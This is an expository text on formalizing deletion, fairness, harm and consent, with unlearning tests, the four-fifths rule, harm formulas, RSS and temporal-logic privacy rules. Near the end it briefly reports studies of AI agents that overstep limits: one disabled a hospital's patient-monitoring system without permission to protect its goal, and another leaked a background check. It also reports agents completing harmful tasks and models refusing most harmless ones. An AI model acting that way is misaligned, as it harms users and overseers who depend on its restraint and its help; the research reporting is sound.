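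Garg and colleagues' main definition of data deletion is stricter than the GDPR in some ways. It requires a company to delete both a person's data and anything derived from it, while they read the GDPR as requiring only the first. It also forbids the company to show the data to anyone else, because the company could not then return the world to its earlier state. The GDPR allows publication, but a company that must erase published data has to take reasonable steps to inform others who process it. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker definition for companies that share data with others who also delete it.

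A public message board shows why the main definition is too strict. If Bob reads Alice's post, he has seen something he would not have seen without her, so no working message board can comply. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) proposes "deletion-as-control" instead. After deletion, the company's internal state must be one it could plausibly have reached from other people's messages alone. The company must therefore remove Alice's post, but it can keep a copy that Bob made and published himself.

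The paper compares four definitions of data deletion on four services. One of them, simulatable deletion, lets a company keep anything about a person that somebody else has already seen.

| Definition | Private file storage | Public message board | Model trained once on users' data | Phone directory with usage statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Works | Impossible | Works | Impossible |
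| Simulatable deletion | Works | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak |
| Machine unlearning | Does not apply | Does not apply | Works | Does not apply |
| Deletion-as-control | Works | Works | Works | Works |

### What deletion means for a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains that since 2015, researchers have usually taken the ideal to be deleting the data and retraining the model from scratch. Because training involves chance, a method that needs less computation counts as perfect if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

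Perfect retraining can still violate privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that retraining constrains what the outputs "are", while privacy depends on what they "reveal". If Rick, the new employee in the earlier salary example, asks for deletion and the company recalculates its average salary exactly, anyone who saw both averages can again work out what he earns. Deletion can also expose an employee who stays, because if everyone else asks for deletion, the new average is that employee's salary.

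A company can instead train a model with differential privacy, discard the data and then ignore all deletion requests. Cohen and colleagues prove that this satisfies deletion-as-control, because no single person's data had much influence on the model.

The two approaches differ most when everyone asks for deletion. Retraining on an empty dataset would produce a useless model, whereas the differentially private model would keep working as well as before. Someone who sees erasure as a way to protect privacy might accept the second outcome, but someone who wants to stop a company from profiting from their data probably would not. Article 17 does not clearly settle which of them is right.

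The law may require less than retraining. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that anonymizing personal data is enough, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. But then a company has to show that its model is anonymous, which again raises the question of singling out and the EDPB's draft criteria.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so developers use approximations, often without proof that they work. Some of these approximations cannot work in general. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) presents theoretical limits on matching a retrained model's predictions. The result does not cover methods that use the remaining data, prepare for deletion during training or come with certain formal guarantees.

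Most evaluations check whether a model still produces the deleted information. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), models that pass such tests often differ internally from models retrained without the data. This matters if someone can later recover what remains of the data.

Tests that try to recover deleted information also have problems. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some of these tests add new information to the model, which can make a successful deletion look like a failure. They also found that results vary greatly between tasks, and concluded that current tests may overstate success in some cases and understate it in others.

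Even a reliable test of the model would not cover a whole product. An AI agent may also keep Alice's data in a search index or a memory file, and a later update could bring the data back. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that tests of models do not yet show that data has been removed throughout such systems. Developers therefore have an exact definition of deletion, but it is usually impractical to follow, and the tests can't show how close they came to meeting it.

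### The four-fifths rule

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately excludes members of one group. Under the traditional approach, workers must first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, but the workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

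In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants fails the rule, because the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

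A program can check this in one line, and regulators rather than researchers chose the number. But meeting the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for lawful hiring. An employer that fails it can justify the practice, and one that passes may still face legal trouble if a smaller difference is statistically significant.

A hiring process can also fail the four-fifths rule even when each of its steps passes. If an exam has a ratio of 85%, and an interview has the same ratio among those who passed the exam, each step passes. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, which fails.

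An employer can be liable for a discriminatory step in a selection process even if the overall result is not discriminatory. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed the exam could still sue over it.

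### Why fairness definitions conflict

Comparing selection rates doesn't show whether the decisions were accurate. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both measures of fairness seem reasonable, but a program usually can't satisfy both.

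Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, shows why with a short formula. It uses four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have it.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people with the outcome whom the program misses.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags by mistake.

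They must satisfy

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose an employer uses a program to reject applicants who are likely to quit within a year. The program is equally reliable for two groups, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, but half of group A would quit and only a fifth of group B. For 1,000 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would quit | 500 | 200 |
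| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would stay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An applicant from group A who would have stayed is four times as likely to be rejected by mistake as one from group B. The employer also fails the four-fifths rule, because it accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 62.5%.

The employer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but if the PPV stayed the same, the program would then miss 80% of the people in group A who would quit. The employer could instead keep the false negative rates equal and raise group B's false positive rate to 20%. Then only half of the flagged people in group B would quit, compared with 80% in group A.

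Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same probability of the outcome in each group, the average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in each group, and the average score of people who do not have it should also be the same in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

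This rules out the strategy that worked for FERPA, where anything that met the strictest reading of the law also met the milder ones. A program that satisfies one reading of fairness often has to violate another, so no single reading covers the rest. Someone has to choose which errors matter most, and that choice may differ between hiring and bail. The formula also uses the base rates as they are, even though they may reflect discrimination. For instance, group A may quit more often because managers treat its members badly.

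### How US policy on disparate impact changed

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. That December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office objected that the guidelines create liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to consider race. In its view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination".

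Other agencies made similar changes. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July and will treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August, Appel's *FTC pares back disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had cut back its use of disparate impact. The commission argued that disparate impact cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

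The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

Under the Justice Department's reading, an employer's selection rates would matter mainly as evidence of intent. A program could still calculate the 80% ratio correctly, but the ratio would no longer measure what the government enforces. An employer also cannot raise a low ratio by using a different cutoff score for each race, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids that.

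The same act wrote disparate impact into the employment statute, and agencies cannot repeal a statute. Workers can therefore still bring these claims themselves, although courts may accept the department's narrower reading. If the EEOC withdraws the 1978 guidelines, judges can still compare selection rates, but the agency will no longer have a rule that sets the threshold at 80%.

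## Can harm be specified formally?

Philosophers often start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Like the definitions of copying and deletion, this account compares the real world with an alternative one. It faces so many counterexamples that Ben Bradley called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic concepts.

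Preemption is one problem for the comparative account of harm. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off. The account therefore implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

Omissions cause the opposite problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, although most people would say that Batman merely failed to do him a favor. If Batman were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid for the clubs, withholding them would clearly be harmful. Whether Batman harms Robin therefore depends on the baseline of what Robin could expect to happen.

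### Two drugs with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the comparative account of harm into a formula. It starts with a causal model, a set of equations that determine each event from its causes and from hidden factors, such as a patient's genes. A researcher can change the action in the equations, keep the hidden factors the same, and calculate what would have happened.

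Let a be the action taken, y its outcome, ā a default action chosen for comparison, and U the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action could have produced. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero. Averaging h over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

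Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Drug A cures 60% of those who would otherwise die and has no effect on the rest. Drug B cures everyone except the 20% who are allergic to it, whom it kills. Suppose the allergy has nothing to do with whether a patient would have survived untreated. For every 100 patients:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but survive | 30 | 40 |
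| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
| Would have survived untreated, and survive | 50 | 40 |
| Would have survived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

If survival has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for Drug A and 0.1 for Drug B. Drug B kills 10 patients who would have survived without treatment, but it also saves 10 more than Drug A of those who would have died, so the same number survive overall.

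An AI system that maximizes expected utility would be indifferent between the drugs. To make it prefer Drug A, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so the system maximizes U − λh. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much extra weight harm gets. They applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. Compared with the dose that worked best on average, a slightly lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

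A simpler approach would be to train the system on feedback that penalizes deaths from Drug B more heavily. This could work for these two drugs, but Richens and colleagues prove that it cannot work everywhere. Under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favor a needlessly harmful action under some change in how actions affect outcomes, even after retraining. The theorem does not establish how often such changes happen in practice.

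### What a trial cannot reveal

A clinical trial would show that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of patients on either drug survive. It would not show what share of patients would have lived untreated but are killed by Drug B. That share is 10% if the allergy is independent of the disease, 0% if everyone with the allergy would have died anyway, and 20% if they would all have survived untreated. The survival rates are the same in all three cases.

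More data of the same kind would not help, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the definition of harm to sequences of decisions. The same problem arises there because the formula requires the correlation between a person's outcomes under two treatments, which cannot be determined from data.

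Suppose a treatment raises patients' health scores by 1 point on average, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 with or without it. By Li and colleagues' formula, the treatment makes 36% of patients worse off if scores with and without treatment are uncorrelated, but 13% if the correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations to see whether the conclusion changes.

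### A default outcome instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also use causal models, but they replace the default action with a default utility, d, the level of well-being that the person could expect. An event X = x with outcome o harms someone if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: there is an alternative x′ and a better outcome o′ such that X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

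"Caused" has a technical meaning here, based on Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an event caused an outcome, a researcher changes the event and may hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If the researcher holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

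Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin in the golf clubs example. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is the utility of having none, and he is not below it. If he were Batman's longtime caddy and received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

Sometimes a harmful act prevents something worse. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, although he would have been hurt much more if it had done nothing. Beckers and colleagues call this harm but not "strict harm", which has a further condition:

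- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would have followed from x′ with no other facts held fixed.

Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he could have, adding "alert Bob" to the list of options turns the harm into strict harm. The definition does not specify whether that option belongs on the list.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure the amount of harm as

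max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

using whichever alternative makes this number largest. They take survival as the default for the two drugs. Drug B then harms 20% of patients, because it kills everyone with the allergy, including those whom the disease would have killed later. Drug A harms 16%, because 80% of the 20 patients who die on it would have survived on Drug B.

### Where the definitions disagree

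Both groups conclude that Drug B is more harmful, but they start from different inputs and get different numbers:

| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How events cause each other | Causal model | Causal model |
| How good each outcome is | Utility function | Utility function |
| Baseline | Default action | Default utility |
| Further choice | Which causal paths to count | Which alternatives to include |
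| Patients harmed by Drug A | 0% | 16% |
| Patients harmed by Drug B | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who had only Drug B and wanted to minimize harm would then leave everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every 100 would die. This is a good reason not to minimize harm alone, but the rule that Richens and colleagues propose also counts benefits. It values Drug B at 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment at 0.5, so it favors no treatment only if λ, the weight on harm, is above 3.

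Richens and colleagues reply that medicine usually measures a drug's harm against a placebo, not against the best possible treatment for each patient. It does seem odd to say that Drug A harmed someone it merely failed to save.

They also give a counterexample. An officer does not swim out to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The officer's choice made no difference, but under the definition by Beckers and colleagues he harmed the soldier, because the definition allows a researcher to hold fixed the fact that the other sniper did not shoot. With that fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded.

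Richens and colleagues handle preemption by ignoring some causal paths. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and conclude that Alice harmed him. But they admit that this is not always right. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In a second case, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The same equations describe both cases, but Richens and colleagues ignore the effect on Eve only in the theft, because intuitively Alice harms Bob in the theft but not in the shooting. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether an act was harmful if someone needs that answer to choose which paths to ignore.

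Both groups consider the adjustable baseline an advantage because it shows people what they disagree about. But a company could abuse it by choosing whatever its AI system already does as the default action. The system would then never cause harm under the first formula.

### A formal duty of care

A doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction has harmed the patient, but a court may well find the doctor was not negligent. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, liability often depends on whether people took reasonable care, as well as whether they caused harm.

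Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote a mathematical version of this duty for driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, and wanted a proof because testing alone would take too long. By their estimate, showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to its planning software would mean starting again.

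A car can't avoid every accident. If it is surrounded by other cars on a highway and one swerves into it, it has nowhere to go. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It formalizes five common-sense rules, including "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken".

For a car following another on a straight road, the minimum safe distance is

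d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits: the front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and only then brakes at b_min.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is

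20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

If it brakes at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 40.3 and the safe distance to 36.3 meters.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car may take its response time but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the approach as breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions.

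A formal rule for safe distance makes the duty of care machine-checkable, but only after someone has decided what drivers may reasonably assume about each other. A court could still find that a driver who kept the safe distance was careless for another reason.

### Who sets the numbers?

A higher value for b_max covers more emergencies but requires larger gaps. In the extreme case, the rear car would have to assume the front car could stop instantly. At 20 meters per second with b_min at 4, the safe distance would grow from 56.5 to 81.5 meters, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers or between dry and icy roads.

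The approach became part of an industry standard through IEEE, a professional engineering association. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Jack Weast of Intel, Mobileye's parent company, led the working group, and Intel offered RSS as a starting point. According to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, about 30 members adopted the standard, with one vote per organization. IEEE (2022) published it in April as IEEE 2846-2022.

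The standard does not require companies to use RSS. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model must consider, and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes. Unless a regulator steps in, a manufacturer using RSS could change b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² and reduce the required gap by 20 meters. If the car's brakes could not deliver 6 m/s² on a wet road, the proof would no longer apply.

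The IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, also states that the standard excludes perception errors and does not guarantee overall safety. For example, a correct formula for following the vehicle ahead gives no protection if the car fails to detect that vehicle.

### When harmless steps add up

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worried about "butterfly effects", in which an innocent-looking maneuver leads to an accident much later. RSS deals with them by induction. If a car starts with a safe gap and responds properly whenever the gap becomes unsafe, it will avoid hitting the car in front during that episode, and the same argument applies to the next one. So the guarantee doesn't weaken over a long drive, whereas a differential privacy guarantee weakens with each release.

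Causal definitions of harm can miss harm that several agents cause together. Suppose three AI agents each send a large request to a hospital's server, and any two requests are enough to crash it. The server would still have crashed if one request had been missing, so under the comparative account no single request did harm. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, no single request counts as harmful either, but a pair of requests does if a researcher tests them together. The researcher has to know which combination to test, and 30 requests have more than a billion combinations.

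Small risks add up. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Most buyers would still prefer the faster car. To match this preference, the paper lets the modeler treat such tiny probabilities as zero. That may describe how one buyer thinks, but a regulator responsible for the whole fleet could not ignore the risk, because the faster cars would cause about five more deaths over 10 million trips.

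### Harm definitions for AI agents

To apply the formula from Richens and colleagues to a chatbot, a developer would have to know what each user would have done without the chatbot's answer. In the earlier door lock example, the developer would have to estimate how likely the stranger was to commit the burglary if the chatbot refused to answer.

An agent that acts on its own also has to predict the effects of its actions. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that harm often comes one or two steps after an action, and language-model agents mostly lack a model that can predict such harm. The paper tests predictive models in artificial worlds whose causal equations the researchers know, so they can check every prediction. Developers don't have these equations for a hospital or an office, so they can't check every prediction there in the same way.

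An observer also cannot work out from an AI system's behavior alone how harmful the system expects its decisions to be, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. As with the survival rates in the drug trial, different causal models can fit the same observations.

Other recent projects describe harm in words instead. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for checking the safety of AI agents, uses a list of categories such as financial harm and privacy harm. One category includes inaction and "missed opportunities", but the list has no default to separate harm from a failure to help, so it has the same problem as the golf clubs example. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes specific acts, such as disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour without permission, and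 compares them with each other to place them on a scale of severity. Such a scale can replace part of a utility function, but not the causal model or the baseline.

An agent may know that something is harmful and still fail to notice it. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents on tasks where they had to piece the danger together from what was on the screen. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of cases without extended reasoning, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with it. They completed at least 91.8% of matching harmless tasks, so they were capable of the work and were not refusing everything.

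Some proprietary models caused harm far less often, but three of the five completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless tasks. If harm is measured against a default of doing nothing, an agent that refuses every task causes no harm.

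## Can consent be specified formally?

An act that would otherwise wrong someone can be permissible if that person consents to it. A hospital that sends a patient's record to her employer violates her privacy, unless she asked it to. A formal specification of consent has to distinguish the record of consent from its validity. A program can check the record, which lists who agreed to what, when and for which purpose. Validity depends on what the person understood and how free she was to refuse.

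Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person gave it. People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service did not need.

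| Requirement | What a program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The entry names a purpose and a recipient | Whether the purpose is narrow enough |
| Informed | The notice appeared before she clicked | Whether she understood it |
| Freely given | People who refused still got the service | Whether she feared her employer's reaction |
| Withdrawn | Processing stopped after she withdrew | Whether withdrawing was as easy as agreeing |

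Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp drew a similar distinction in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In one sense, a patient consents when she intentionally authorizes a treatment, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her decision. In another sense, she consents when she satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing a form. A patient can consent in one sense but not the other. A competent adult may sign a form she has misunderstood, and a 15-year-old may autonomously authorize a treatment for which the law requires a parent's signature.

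A drafter can formalize much of the institutional sense of consent, because an institution can write rules that can be checked against a log. "Substantial understanding" is a standard, and most of the evidence for it is in the patient's mind. A company that has to prove consent under the GDPR therefore needs a record, but the record alone is not sufficient.

### Privacy as a rule about flows

Much of the formal work on consent builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of a social setting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) explains that each norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", the condition under which the information may flow. When a patient tells her doctor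 about her symptoms in confidence, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and confidentiality is the transmission principle.

*Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) lists consent as one of several transmission principles, along with confidentiality, reciprocity and notice, so some information flows are appropriate without consent. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital disclose a record for treatment or disease control without asking the patient (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010, *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*). Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, offered contextual integrity as an alternative to "notice-and-consent", the usual US approach to online privacy.

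Someone still has to decide which norms deserve to be followed. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* holds that a norm is legitimate insofar as it supports the purposes and values of its setting, and deciding whether it does is a moral judgment. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis argues that adopting contextual integrity as the legal standard would systematically favor "data-hungry corporations" over individuals. Formalizing the theory would not settle this dispute, because a program can apply a norm exactly even if the norm is bad.

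### A disclosure rule in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses privacy norms in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as "at some point in the past". A program can then check a formula against a trace, which is a sequence of states and actions such as a hospital's log.

The logic distinguishes positive norms, which permit a disclosure if a condition holds, from negative norms, which permit it only if a condition holds. A disclosure is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies. For example, HIPAA has a positive norm that permits disclosures for treatment and a negative norm that generally requires a patient's authorization for psychotherapy notes. A therapist who sends these notes to another clinic for treatment satisfies the positive norm,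 but breaks the law if the patient has not authorized the disclosure and no exception applies.

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, work through a simplified rule. Someone may send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has previously consented. With slightly simplified notation, the rule for every sender p₁, recipient p₂, message m, purpose u, patient q and type of information t is

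[send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ purpose(m, u) ∧ tagged(m, q, t) ∧ health(t)] → [(doctor(p₂, q) ∧ treatment(u)) ∨ ONCE consents(q, p₁, p₂, t)].

The left side picks out messages that the sender has tagged as containing health information. The right side gives the two ways such a message can be lawful. ONCE means "now or at some earlier time".

In their example, with names replacing the original letters, Dr. Ames sends Dr. Bell a message at time 7. Its purpose is a medical test, and it is tagged as containing Carol's medications. An auditor checks the log at time 10. The program finds one message that fits the left side, substitutes the names and tests the right side. If Bell is not Carol's doctor and Carol has not consented, both options are false and the program reports a violation. If Bell is her doctor, the first option is true and the message complies.

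The same formula also gives verdicts when Carol consents:

| Is Bell Carol's doctor? | Carol's consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Violation |
| Yes | None | Compliant |
| No | Given at time 5 | Compliant |
| No | Given at time 8 | Violation |
| No | Given at time 5, withdrawn at time 6 | Compliant |

The last verdict is wrong if Carol has a right to withdraw, as she would under the GDPR. The formula asks only whether she ever consented. A drafter can fix this by replacing the final condition with

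(NOT withdraws(q, p₁, p₂, t)) SINCE consents(q, p₁, p₂, t),

which is true only if she consented and has not withdrawn since. DeYoung and colleagues use the same operator for a rule in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a US financial privacy law. Before a bank shares certain customer data with an outside company, it must have given the customer notice and enough time to opt out, and the customer must not have done so since.

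The verdicts also depend on the log. If Carol signed a paper form that nobody entered in the log, the program will report a violation that did not happen. To avoid this, Garg, Jia and Datta let each fact be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks what it can and returns the remaining conditions for someone to check later. But it does not detect a sender who tags a message incorrectly. It also treats "consents" as a fact that a log can establish, so the message still counts as compliant if Carol clicked "agree" without reading the notice.

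### How much of HIPAA can a program check?

DeYoung and colleagues encoded all the disclosure requirements in six sections of HIPAA, along with the corresponding parts of GLBA. The result is about 120 pages long, including the legal text and explanations. The HIPAA part has 84 clauses: 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions.

A clause contains several basic conditions, such as "the recipient is a doctor". Garg, Jia and Datta counted 881 such conditions and classified 578 (66%) as subjective, meaning that a person has to judge whether they hold. They estimated that hospitals could make 402 of the subjective conditions checkable with modest design work, such as standardizing message formats. That would leave 176 conditions, or 20% of the total, to human judgment.

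They estimated that a program could then check every condition in 17 of the 84 clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. These counts are a poor measure of a hospital's actual workload, because they weight every clause equally, whether it applies every hour or once a year.

Many of the remaining conditions concern beliefs or purposes. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects a crime. The encoding includes a condition for this suspicion, but a person has to fill in the answer.

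Writing the formulas also exposed a gap in GLBA. The law limits what an outside company may do with customer data it "receives from a financial institution". Suppose a bank gives data to company A, which lawfully passes it to company B. Because B did not receive the data from the bank, the limit does not apply when B passes it to company C. DeYoung and colleagues call this a loophole and offer a formula that traces the data back to the bank through any number of companies.

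### What is an action for?

People usually consent to the use of their data for a particular purpose, so checking whether an action was consented to requires knowing its purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) proposes that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible.

Tschantz and colleagues judge whether an action was for a purpose by asking whether the rest of the plan would have served that purpose less well without it. They imagine a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice that analyzes X-rays. He sends a patient's record there and claims that he did it to reach a diagnosis. If the X-ray already showed the problem clearly, sending the record added nothing, so it was not for diagnosis. The test doesn't require an action to be necessary, because if either an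 MRI or the specialist analysis would have given the diagnosis, neither was necessary, yet whichever one the doctor chose was for diagnosis.

The doctor's situation can be represented as a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and a score for how well each action serves diagnosis. A program can then work out which sequences of actions are best for diagnosis. If the doctor's behavior matches none of them, he was not acting only for diagnosis. If it does match, he may still have been acting for profit, because an auditor sees only what he did, not what he planned.

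They tested whether this definition fits ordinary usage by surveying people about a hospital whose policy is to share records with outside specialists "only for the purpose of providing that patient with treatment". They analyzed 187 responses. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient, 95% said the worker had obeyed the policy, even though the treatment failed. When the worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the worker had not obeyed it. The scenarios mentioned plans explicitly, which may have encouraged people to judge by them. Still, the results count against the simpler test of whether an action actually furthered the purpose.

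### Do AI agents respect these norms?

An AI agent with access to someone's email and documents has to make these judgments many times a day. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate for the hiring manager. The agent running on GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check in the files and included details from it in the update.

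For each task, a language model listed information the agent could share and information it had to keep from certain people. The model then judged each protected item from the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone largely unconcerned. An item stayed on the list only if all three objected to sharing it. Further checks confirmed that a written privacy policy prohibited the disclosure and that the agent could finish the task without sharing the item.

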